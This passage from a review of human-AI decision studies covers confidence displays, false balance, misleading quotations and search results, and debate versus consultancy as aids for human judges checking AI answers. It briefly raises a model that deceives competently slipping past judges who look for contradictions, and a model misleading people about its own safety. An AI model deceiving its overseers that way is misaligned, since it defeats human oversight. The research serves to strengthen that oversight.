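Whether to show that person the score depends on the shape of *V*. Suppose half the statements have a score of 0.4 and half have a score of 0.6. The designer can show each score, or tell people only that half of all the statements are true. Showing the scores gives an accuracy halfway between *V*(0.4) and *V*(0.6), and hiding them gives *V*(0.5). Showing the scores is therefore better if the graph of *V* curves upwards, and hiding them is better if it curves downwards. The graph could curve downwards if a confident score made people stop checking for themselves.

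This method assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability people see, not on its wording or on which statements the designer selects. The assumption was nearly right, and the predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the later results.

#### What the experiment found

In an experiment in July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They saw the assistant's score and could search the web, but the assistant gave no reasons. The graph of *V* curved upwards, so the method recommended showing the score whenever a person judged a statement. It also recommended accepting the assistant's verdict when the score was below 0.33 or above 0.69. At a score of 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, while the assistant could do no better than chance.

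A second experiment that September compared five arrangements, using new participants. The table adds the accuracy of the assistant alone.

| Who judged | What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People judged everything | No score | 68.9% |
| People judged everything | The exact score | 72.3% |
| People judged everything | One of three scores: low, middle or high | 72.5% |
| The assistant judged everything | | 73.3% |
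| The assistant judged confident cases, people the rest | No score | 74.7% |
| The assistant judged confident cases, people the rest | The exact score | 74.9% |

Hiding the assistant's assessment lowers accuracy by about 3.5 points (p < 0.001) when people have to make every decision. It makes no measurable difference when they judge only the cases the assistant is unsure about, because a score near 50% gives them very little information. The best arrangement beat the assistant alone by 1.6 points, the same gain as routing to unaided judges in the Google DeepMind study. Nearly all of the improvement came from choosing which cases to give to people.

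Participants in this experiment did not rely on the assistant too much. When it was confident, they would have been right more often if they had followed it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to participants' overconfidence. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting participants' distrust of the AI would raise it by 0.1.

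A bare number may be less persuasive than an explanation, which could account for the difference from Si's experiment. But judges in the Google DeepMind study over-relied on a verdict with a confidence score even when they saw no reasoning, so the lack of an explanation probably isn't the whole reason.

The researchers also estimated results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, it classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements correctly. The best arrangement would give people 13.9% of the cases, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would improve on the model alone by only 0.4 percentage points. If people judged every case and saw the model's scores, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These estimates assume that people would respond to the new model's scores as they did to the old one's. Some of the model's apparent mistakes were also due to faulty labels. In a check of 20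 cases where it disagreed with the official label, 12 labels were wrong or ambiguous.

### Asking the judge first

Judges who have already given an answer may be more inclined to question advice that contradicts it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea on 199 people. Participants saw a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the photographs. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others used one of three designs meant to make them think first:

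- They gave their own answer, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.

The three designs did not differ significantly, and the researchers report the results for all three together, so the effect of asking first can't be separated from the effect of a button or a delay. This table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

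| What participants saw | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation immediately | 56% | 8% |
| One of the three designs | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people who were shown its suggestion right away followed it 64% of the time. The three designs reduced this to 48% (p = 0.003), but people using them still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

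Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have answered fewer questions correctly on the meals the AI got right. Their accuracy on those meals was about 67%, by a rough calculation from the table, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. Professionals may lose more accuracy. Le and colleagues describe studies in which radiologists who made a decision first were less likely to use AI advice, even though the AI was more accurate than they were.

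#### What judges thought of it

Participants rated the three designs as more complex than the immediate suggestion (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also liked and trusted them slightly less on average, but those differences were not statistically significant. People who liked and trusted the version they used more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An organisation that chooses a display by asking judges which they prefer may therefore choose one that misleads them.

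The benefit also depended on how much participants enjoy demanding mental work. On the meals the AI got wrong, the three designs raised the share of completely correct answers from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy it more and from 3% to 6% among the others, though the smaller increase could be chance. Both groups got significantly better at picking the ingredient to remove.

Miller objects that asking the judge first only delays the AI's recommendation. The judge still receives one recommendation and the case for it, with no help in assessing the alternatives. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) describes another way to start with the judge, in which people set out their own reasoning and the AI extends it instead of offering a separate opinion.

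### Two fluent cases on a one-sided question

When nearly all the evidence supports one answer, showing a case for each side can make the question look evenly balanced. For example, an assistant could write a fluent paragraph arguing that strawberries contain no vitamin C. A judge who knew nothing about fruit would see one paragraph for the claim and one against, both argued confidently.

The results from 2023 are consistent with this objection but don't prove it. Si and colleagues read judges' written reasons and found that 41.8% of decisions rested on which explanation seemed stronger. One judge thought the supporting explanation was "trying too hard". If people decide on impressions like these, a well-written case for the wrong answer can cancel out a sound case for the right one. When ChatGPT was right, accuracy fell from 87% to 73%, as it would under false balance. Accuracy would also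 have fallen if judges could tell that the evidence was one-sided but not which side it favoured. Si and colleagues didn't ask judges how evenly matched they thought the evidence was.

ChatGPT sometimes revealed the correct answer by failing to argue against it. For example, one true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. When arguing that this was false, ChatGPT wrote that Neptune has 14 moons, "contradicting the claim that it has more than 13". In 26.9% of decisions, judges relied on both explanations supporting the same answer, even though ChatGPT was instructed to argue for opposite ones.

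Newer models write more competently and probably make fewer such mistakes, so false balance may be a greater danger now. It is somewhat reassuring that right answers had an advantage in Khan's 2024 debates, but those debates included rebuttals and quotation checks, and a pair of separate explanations has neither.

#### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to instruct the assistant to concede when it finds no good case for an answer, rather than invent one. The 2018 debate proposal allowed something similar by letting both debaters choose the same answer. Judges in Si's experiment benefited when ChatGPT conceded by accident, but the researchers did not test deliberate concessions. The method also depends on the assistant recognising a bad case, which it may fail to do on the questions it gets wrong.

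Another remedy is to show a number for how strong each piece of evidence is. The house-price experiment and the income experiment both did this, with opposite results. Neither tested the same evidence without the numbers, so they don't show whether the numbers prevent false balance. The numbers are also easier to produce for a statistical model with a fixed list of facts than for a written argument. For a claim about strawberries, someone would first have to estimate how likely each quotation would be if the claim were false.

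The assistant could instead show one overall probability beside the two cases. Agarwal and colleagues found that three broad levels worked as well as exact scores, so the assistant could simply show "probably true", "uncertain" or "probably false". They tested this without any arguments, and it might work differently beside two cases. It would also tell judges which answer the assistant considers more likely, so they might again defer to the assistant, which the second case was meant to prevent.

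Designers can avoid much of the problem by showing two opposing cases only when the assistant is unsure, much as Miller's system leaves out unlikely diagnoses. This restriction may prevent harm without providing a benefit, because opposing cases did not make judges more accurate even when the Google DeepMind team showed them only on uncertain sentences. If the assistant is unsure about a question that has a clear answer, it will still present the two sides as equally strong.

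## How search results and quotations can mislead without a verdict

Judges can't copy a verdict they aren't shown, and search results with quotations helped the less practised judges in the Google DeepMind study. But the assistant still chose that evidence when it worded the search, selected and ordered a few results, took a passage from each page, and either named the source or left it out. Any of these choices can favour one answer, even if every quotation is accurate.

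### An accurate quotation for a false claim

In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Greta Warren and colleagues asked people to assess an AI system's fact-checks. In one, the system wrongly rated as true the claim that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. One version of its explanation quoted a web page's statement that "the vast majority of brands on the shelves have mesh tea bags" containing 20–30% plastic, and its figure of 11.6 billion microplastics released by a single bag. Both quotations match the page, so software that checks for invented quotations would not flag them.

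The sentence just before the first quotation is "Yes, but not all tea bags." The page belongs to Organic India, a tea company, which goes on to say its own bags contain no plastic. The system's other source, The Tea Spot, is also a tea company and says the same about its bags. Both pages therefore contradict the claim, although the quotations from them seem to support it. A careful reader might notice that "the vast majority" does not mean "all", but a figure in the billions draws attention to the harm instead.

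The table shows how a designer could repair a display that contained only the first quotation. The searches and the statement about gaps are invented for this example.

| Choice | Original display | Repaired display |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | "microplastics in tea bags" | The same search, and "tea bags without plastic" |
| Quotation | Most brands have mesh bags containing 20–30% plastic | The same quotation, with the sentence before it: "Yes, but not all tea bags" |
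| Source | Not named | Organic India, a company that sells plastic-free tea bags |
| Gaps | Not mentioned | "These searches found no independent test of bags sold as plastic-free" |

Adding one sentence is enough to cast doubt on "all". The source's name also matters, because a company that sells plastic-free tea bags has a reason to emphasise the plastic in other brands and to vouch for its own. The last row shows that the evidence against the claim comes only from sellers. The repaired display still leaves the verdict to the judge.

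Cutting a quotation can also remove a condition that the speaker attached. Another claim in the experiment was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. A social media post had attributed this to the Canadian professor Thomas Homer-Dixon. According to a fact-check that participants could read, the post got part of his statement right but left out that he was describing badly placed windmills, and that one on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less.

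### How the wording of a search affects what it finds

People are often told to search online when they doubt a news story. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) tested this advice in five experiments with people in the United States. Participants rated recent popular articles as true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. Six professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and their most common rating counted as correct. The table shows, in percentage points, how much searching changed the share of articles that participants rated as true.

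| Comparison | Time since publication | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| People encouraged to search, and people who were not | Up to 48 hours | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| The same people before and after searching | Up to 48 hours | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| The same people before and after searching | 3 to 6 months | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| The same people before and after searching, COVID-19 articles only | Up to 72 hours | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
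| People required to search with Google, and people who were not | Up to 72 hours | +10.7 | +15 |

In all five experiments, searching made people more likely to believe false articles. The effects were small by the usual standards (Cohen's *d* between 0.12 and 0.21). In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called one true changed their answer to false.

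In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded what people typed and the first ten results Google returned. Belief in false articles rose among people who got at least 10% of their links from unreliable news sites, but not among people who saw only very reliable ones. This doesn't prove that the unreliable sites caused the increase, because participants' own searches determined which sites they saw. People with weaker digital skills, for example, were more likely to get poor results.

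The wording of a search strongly affected its results. When people pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77% of their searches returned at least one unreliable news site, compared with 21% of other searches. Part of the gap came from searches that found the original article again, but with that article excluded, the figures were still 57% and 18%.

One of the false articles claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included that phrase, 63% returned at least one unreliable site, while searches that included "famine" without "engineered" before it returned none. Reliable outlets are unlikely to use the full phrase, so a search for it mostly finds pages that repeat the story. Researchers call this kind of gap in reliable coverage a "data void".

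Searching doesn't always have this effect. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos before and after looking for information online, and their average credibility rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The two studies used different material and measures, so it is hard to say why their results differ. The effect of searching may depend largely on whether there is already a good rebuttal to find.

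### How the order of results shifts opinion

The order of search results can influence people even when everyone has access to the same pages. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all*, Epstein and Li (2024) recruited 1,137 people for three experiments, on artificial intelligence, fracking, and whether people are born gay. They excluded participants with strong opinions on the topic. Participants read a short summary of each side, gave their opinion, and then had up to 15 minutes with an imitation of Google before giving their opinion again.

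In the experiment on artificial intelligence, the search engine offered 30 real web pages, six to a screen. One group saw the pages most favourable to AI first and the most critical last, a second saw the reverse order, and a third saw favourable and critical pages alternately. In the first two groups, 25.0% more people chose the view their ranking favoured after the search than before it. The increase was 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for the third topic.

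These percentages are relative to the number of people who held the favoured view before searching, which makes the effect sound larger than it was. In the experiment on AI, the number holding that view rose from 124 to 155 of the 246 people in the two groups (about 50% to 63%). This is still a large shift for a change that removed no pages and altered no text. About 38% of the people in these groups noticed that the results were biased.

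Epstein and Li measured opinions on questions that mostly have no agreed answer, so the results don't show how often a biased order would lead a judge to a wrong answer. They collected the data on AI and fracking in March 2016, and people's search habits may have changed since then.

### Whether people open the sources

Many AI systems now attach links to their answers, which helps only if people follow the links or respond sensibly to seeing them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* with 308 people and an invented AI system called Theta. Each participant answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They saw Theta's answer to each question, either alone or with an explanation, three links, or both. Half of Theta's answers were right.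 Participants could follow the links but were asked not to search for themselves.

| What came with Theta's answer | Accuracy when Theta was right | Accuracy when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Accuracy was low when Theta was wrong partly because the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot test. Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Links without an explanation raised accuracy in both cases, and did the most to help people reject wrong answers. On these figures, links alone give higher overall accuracy than links with an explanation only if Theta is right less than about 57% of the time.

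Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link to a source, and only 45 opened at least one on all four questions that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links but didn't open any. The people who opened links may have been more careful, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. Opening a link also roughly doubled the time spent on a question, from 1.08 to 2.11 minutes.

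Some participants said that an answer was more credible just because it had links. That did no obvious harm here because the links were real and relevant, and the pages tended to be accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that bad sources might make a wrong answer more convincing to people who don't open the links.

#### Contradictions within an explanation

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put the share at about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was contradictory and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent (p = 0.002).

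The researchers had not planned these contradictions, and each was tied to a particular question, so some of the difference may come from the questions themselves. Still, many people seem able to use a contradiction if they can see it. A display that trims an explanation or a quotation to its most persuasive sentence may remove the detail that would have made them doubt it.

### Putting the evidence one click away

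The experiment with the tea bag claim made the evidence much easier to reach. Warren and colleagues recruited 208 people, without selecting for expertise, and gave each of them eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, the screen showed a verdict by a fairly small open model (Qwen2.5-14B), a certainty score, and two boxes that opened to show the passages the model had used. Participants had five minutes per claim and could read the passages without leaving the page.

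The researchers varied three things. The model's verdict was right for half the claims, and its certainty was above 50% for half. Each participant saw all four combinations, but only one of three types of explanation:

- A verdict explanation gave the reasons for the model's answer, with quotations from the passages.
- An uncertainty explanation described which parts of the passages agreed or conflicted, and how this affected the model's certainty.
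- The third group got no real explanation, only a sentence repeating the verdict and the score.

Participants then chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, and marked which information they had relied on.

#### What participants relied on

People opened the evidence far more often than in the experiment with links. All but three of the 208 opened at least some of it, and 64% opened both passages for every claim. They reported using the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, the explanation in 51.8%, the verdict in 41.1%, the certainty score in 31.0% and their own knowledge in 20.3%.

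Having an explanation made people read less of the evidence. Without one, 83% of people opened all the passages, compared with 57% of those who had verdict explanations and 55% of those who had uncertainty explanations. Some people apparently felt they had learned enough from the explanation, alone or with one passage. For the tea bag claim, a person who read only the verdict explanation would have missed the words "not all tea bags", which the uncertainty explanation quoted.

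Even so, the type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's prediction. Overall, they used it 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. They also used it more often when the AI's certainty was high (62.6%) than when it was low (46.5%), although certainty did not indicate whether the prediction was right.

Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, because people may judge a familiar source by its reputation, and told participants to assume that all the evidence was reasonably reliable. Participants often complained about the missing names. Some tried to guess the type of source from the format and language, and some trusted a passage more because it contained statistics. People therefore still judged the sources, but by weaker clues, which can make a tea company's page look authoritative because it has figures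 in the billions.

#### What the task can show

The choice between using the prediction and doing more research measures how willing people were to act on the AI's answer, not how accurately they judged the claims. Someone who asked for more research on a correct verdict may have misjudged it or may just have been cautious, and someone who always asked for more research would never accept a wrong verdict. A follow-up question covered people's reasons, but the main results count all requests for more research together.

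The wording of the task also affected what people paid attention to. In early trials, the researchers asked whether each claim was true, and people often concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added the time limit to direct attention back to the AI. The main experiment did not use the original version, which is closer to the situation of people who see evidence without a verdict.

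Every group could open the evidence, so the experiment can't show that access to it reduced over-reliance, although Warren and colleagues suggest it did. Each combination of certainty and correctness also had only two claims, so one unusual claim could have changed the averages a lot. The clearest finding is that people will read evidence if it is short and on the same screen. Easy access may not be the only reason people read it, since the explanations referred to the passages and people may take fact-checking more seriously than trivia.

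### What carries over to an AI that searches

In the news experiments, people wrote their own searches. An AI assistant that copies a claim's wording could get results from the same data voids, and the judge couldn't tell unless the display included the search terms. But an assistant can rephrase a claim, run several searches and exclude sites known to be unreliable, which few people do by hand. Wording probably affects an AI assistant's search results too, but belief in false articles may not rise by the same 6 to 11 points.

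The ranking experiments may understate the risk, because participants could open any of the 30 pages, even those ranked last, while a judge who is shown three quotations can't see the ones the assistant left out. Omitting the opposing evidence would probably influence people at least as much as putting it last, but none of these experiments tested that. On the other hand, judges trying to answer a factual question correctly may be harder to sway than people forming an opinion on fracking.

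*Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (Wang and Liu, 2024) reports a study in which 1,321 people searched debated topics in sessions of three searches each. Most changes in attitude happened during the first search. If judges respond to an assistant's evidence in the same way, showing evidence for a claim first and evidence against it on a later screen would give the claim an advantage.

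An assistant can also retrieve accurate text about the wrong thing. One claim in the 2026 experiment was that Cristiano Ronaldo was the only captain who did not wear a rainbow armband at the Euro 2020 football championship. One of the model's two passages was about a different armband at the 2022 World Cup. The passage would pass a quotation check, but it encouraged the model's wrong verdict by making Ronaldo's refusal look exceptional.

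### Checks for an evidence display

These checks follow from the experiments above, but none of the experiments tested them as a set.

1. Search for evidence against the claim as well as for it. At least one search should avoid the claim's own wording, especially an unusual phrase such as "engineered famine". Show the judge the search terms, and put the results of both searches on the same screen. If several judges will see the display, half of them should see the opposing results first.

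2. Show the sentences before and after each quotation, and let the judge open a longer passage without leaving the page. Before the display goes out, a person or a second model should read the surrounding text for conditions, exceptions and changes of subject.

3. Name each source and say in a few words what it is, including any stake it has in the answer. A link is not enough, since most people won't open it. If two quotations come from the same organisation, or one page copied the other, say so, because the judge may otherwise count them as independent support.

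4. If a search finds nothing relevant, say so where the evidence would have appeared, and give the search terms. A blank space doesn't tell the judge whether the assistant looked. The wording should be no stronger than the search, so "two searches found no independent test" is better than "there is no independent test".

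## Allowing for what the judge already believes

A judge may already have an opinion on the debate topic, such as a belief that only citrus fruit contains much vitamin C. A judge with no opinion may still know that the assistant rated the claim about strawberries "Accurate", and that the assistant is usually right. Either judge leans towards one answer before reading any arguments. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief, can then make the arguments for that answer seem stronger than they are. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny, adds to the problem when the belief came from an AI.

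### When the judge knows which answer the AI favours

In most debate experiments, the judge cannot tell which debater is defending the answer the model would give if asked directly. Recchia and colleagues expect that judges outside the laboratory will often know or guess. For example, someone deciding whether a powerful model is telling the truth about its own safety knows what the model claims, and may expect it to be right because it does well at other tasks. Recchia and colleagues call this an implicit consultancy effect, because the judge's guess about the model's answer has the same influence as a consultant's advice.

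#### Questioning the model

In their first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The researchers chose the questions so that a model, when asked directly, was right on exactly three of each person's four, and they told participants that it was right most of the time. The model was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 from March 2023. (The introduction to the longer version of the paper names GPT-4, but its methods section and the published version name GPT-3.5.)

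Participants first gave their own answer and said how sure they were. Half of them then read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. Everyone could question the model freely before giving a final answer, but could not use other sources. They spent about seven minutes on each question.

Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model. Afterwards, accuracy was 73% for those who had read the two arguments and 69% for those who had not. The arguments did not significantly increase the gain in accuracy (p = 0.43). The model itself was right 75% of the time. Neither group did better than that, and the group without the arguments did significantly worse (p = 0.003).

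The arguments made people more cautious about the model's answer. The average shift would have taken someone who started at 50% to about 83% in favour of the model's answer without the arguments and about 74% with them. When the model was wrong, participants who had read the arguments were more accurate (p < 0.001), although the researchers had not planned this comparison. These participants did not lose accuracy when the model was right, unlike the AI judges in Kenton and colleagues' open debates.

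Participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model's direct answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations. In 20 of them, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer, so the participant could succeed by agreeing with it. In 40, the participant got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. The other 12 were mostly lucky guesses or slips. People therefore caught the model's mistake by questioning it in only about a fifth of the 192 cases. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that deceives competently or is consistently mistaken.

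#### A second look at an earlier success

These results were less encouraging than those of a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a language model answered more questions correctly than either people or the model alone. The participants thought that cross-examining the model had helped.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts. On MMLU, the question set that tests factual knowledge, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they reached the right answer and 5.6 when they reached the wrong one (p = 0.013). Accuracy was highest when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model. It did not appear on QuALITY, the other question set, whose stories participants had no time to finish.

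Recchia and colleagues suggest that on factual questions, many participants answered when they knew the answer and copied the model when they did not. This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if the person never notices a mistake by the model. In an invented example, a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of two-option questions and guesses the rest, which gives 65% accuracy. A model is right on 60% of the questions the person knows and 60% of those they don't. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the model on the others, they are right 72% of the time (30% + 0.6 × 70%).

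This strategy stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows. The reanalysis weakens the claim that cross-examination explained the success, but it does not prove that participants used this strategy. Harder questions may have led them both to send more messages and to make more mistakes.

#### Researching the model's answer

For their second study, Recchia and colleagues hired more committed judges and gave them more time. The judges were 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions on much the same subjects as before, over several weeks. They gave a probability for each answer, read an answer and explanation by a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and gave a new probability. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, but the freelancers knew only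 that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

Half the participants also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. One question was which of two Lojban sentences best translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differed in one word, which according to GPT-4 meant "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. The list for this question covered the exact meaning of both words, then the rest of the sentence.

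The guidance did not help. Participants with it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74% (p = 0.19). Always accepting GPT-4's answer would have scored 75%, so about 16 hours of research per person did no better than deferring to the model. Specialists who reviewed the guidance thought that only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-specialist towards the right answer. In the first wave of 67 people, the guidance group did slightly but significantly worse. In the second wave, the researchers changed the instructions and paid $15 for each right answer, and the difference disappeared.

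Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong and even when they were paid for right answers. Recchia and colleagues think people took support for any of GPT-4's claims as support for its conclusion. In the Lojban example, confirming the translation of "At the funeral, I" doesn't help determine which sentence is right, but it may make the whole explanation seem more reliable.

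Confirmation bias is one possible explanation, but the questions were also difficult, and what participants found online may have seemed to anyone to support the wrong answer. Aslett and colleagues found that searching could increase belief in false news articles even without an AI's verdict. A better test would compare people who research a question before seeing the AI's answer with people who research it afterwards.

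The closest comparison is a group of ten people who did the research without seeing any AI output. They averaged 73%, about the same as the others, but their scores varied widely. Two got 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two got 50.0% and 58.3%. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers held back the best researchers, but the result suggests that the choice of judge may matter more than the kind of help, at least on questions like these.

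### Judges with opposite views on COVID-19

Strong opinions are a different problem, because the judge may resist a correct answer wherever it comes from. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, screened 650 people to find 34 who agreed with the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. These judges assessed 121 factual claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical masks. In the debates, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds and cited sources, and the judge could question them. In the consultancies, a single copy argued for an assigned answer.

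The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind. The table shows how often judges were right before and after.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Debate's lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points (p < 0.01) |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points (p = 0.2) |
| Everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points (p < 0.01) |

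Rahman and colleagues report that debate helped mainstream judges most, but it raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Debate's lead over consultancy was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate, while it made sceptics more accurate. Sceptics who had a debate also started out slightly more accurate than those who had a consultancy. After allowing for that, debate improved sceptics' accuracy by only 2 points more than consultancy did.

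Before receiving any help, sceptics were nearly as accurate as mainstream judges. A person's general view of the pandemic was therefore a weak predictor of whether they would judge a particular claim correctly. For example, someone who trusts the scientific consensus may reject a true claim about the limits of cloth masks because it sounds like an argument against wearing masks.

#### Who changed their minds

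Mainstream judges went from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates (p < 0.01). Most of the switches in consultancies happened when the consultant argued for the wrong answer. In the 76 sessions where a mainstream judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge kept the right answer only 39.5% of the time. Sceptics in the same position kept it 60.9% of the time.

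Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement with a consultant often triggers resistance, but these figures suggest that many judges gave in. When the consultant was right, judges who had started out wrong accepted the correction 74.7% of the time. People who trust scientific sources may be easier to mislead with citations, which would explain why mainstream judges gave in more often, but the experiment did not test this.

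Debate was better than consultancy at keeping judges from abandoning right answers, but there is no clear evidence that it was better at correcting wrong ones. Among judges who started out right but unsure (confidence of 40% or less), 40.7% switched to the wrong answer after a consultancy and 11.8% after a debate. Among judges who started out wrong, similar shares switched to the right answer after each method at every level of confidence, with no significant differences.

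Debate also gave judges a better sense of how far to trust their answers. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after the session, confidence rose by 20.0 points with consultancy and 9.9 points with debate. Across all judges, stated confidence had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. The consultancy score is worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always saying 50%.

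These results come only from COVID-19 claims. Rahman and colleagues also used claims about climate change, but only with AI judges. Each person judged several claims, so earlier sessions may have influenced later ones.

### Judges with mistaken ideas about unfamiliar topics

Carro and colleagues avoided that problem in their 2026 experiments by having each of their 507 participants judge only one debate or consultancy. They also chose topics on which people were unlikely to have strong opinions. Participants first chose between two general statements, such as that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. The researchers then asked a more specific question, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or paid for research and decided that such flights were not viable. Someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft don't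 exist will probably choose the second answer, which is wrong.

The researchers kept the numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs roughly equal and did not tell the debaters what the judge believed.

| General belief | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| Wrong | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |
| Everyone | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

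The improvement after debate was significant for the group as a whole but not for either half separately. People with a wrong general belief improved most, but more than half of them still gave the wrong answer.

#### Comparing debate with consultancy directly

The debate group began 10 points behind the consultancy group, and almost all of that gap came from people with wrong general beliefs. The paper tests each group against its own starting point and reports no direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges.

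The published figures allow a rough comparison. After the session, 53 of 92 debate judges and 39 of 80 consultancy judges were right, a lead of 8.9 percentage points for debate that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.25). Comparing how much each group changed gives a difference of 18.8 points (p ≈ 0.04, before any correction for the number of tests), but that comparison favours the group that started lower and had more room to improve.

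It is fairer to separate the judges who began with the right answer from those who began with the wrong one. The percentages below are calculated from how often judges changed their answers.

| Judges who began with | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 11% switched to the wrong one (4 of 38) | 44% switched to the wrong one (18 of 41) |
| The wrong answer | 35% switched to the right one (19 of 54) | 41% switched to the right one (16 of 39) |

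Debate and consultancy corrected similar shares of wrong answers, but consultancy led far more judges to abandon right ones. Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern with different topics, models and judges, so it is probably not a coincidence. In a debate, someone always defends the judge's initial answer, whereas a judge who starts out right in a consultancy has to defend that answer alone if the adviser argues for the wrong one.

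This also limits what the two experiments show, because their consultants were wrong about half the time. An adviser that is right 75% or 90% of the time would talk fewer people out of right answers, so debate would have fewer of these mistakes to prevent.

Judges' confidence rose from 57.4 to 73.4 out of 100 after consultancy, and from 58.2 to 67.9 after debate. Consultancy judges became the most confident, although they had become no more accurate.

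#### Whether a correction carries over to a related question

A judge who learns something from a debate should be able to use it to answer other questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, after the debate about the ban on supersonic flights, the new question was whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. A judge who now accepts that supersonic airliners existed has good reason to choose the commercial flight.

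These judges were right on 50.6% of the first questions before the debate and 58.4% of the related questions after it. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, because judges who answered the debated question had almost the same accuracy, 57.6%. But the true difference between these groups could be up to 13 to 15 points in either direction. The 58.4% was also not significantly better than guessing, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the benefit carries over.

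### Voting and discussion

If judges lean in different directions, combining their answers may cancel out some of their mistakes. After their experiment, Carro and colleagues tested this by forming 72 groups of three judges who had read the same debate and taking each group's majority answer. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it (p = 0.028). When they gave more weight to confident judges, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%.

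Most of this improvement came from reading the debate. In two of the experiments that supplied these judges, individuals were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, so a simple majority vote added little. Weighting by confidence changed the result in favour of the right answer in only two of the 72 groups.

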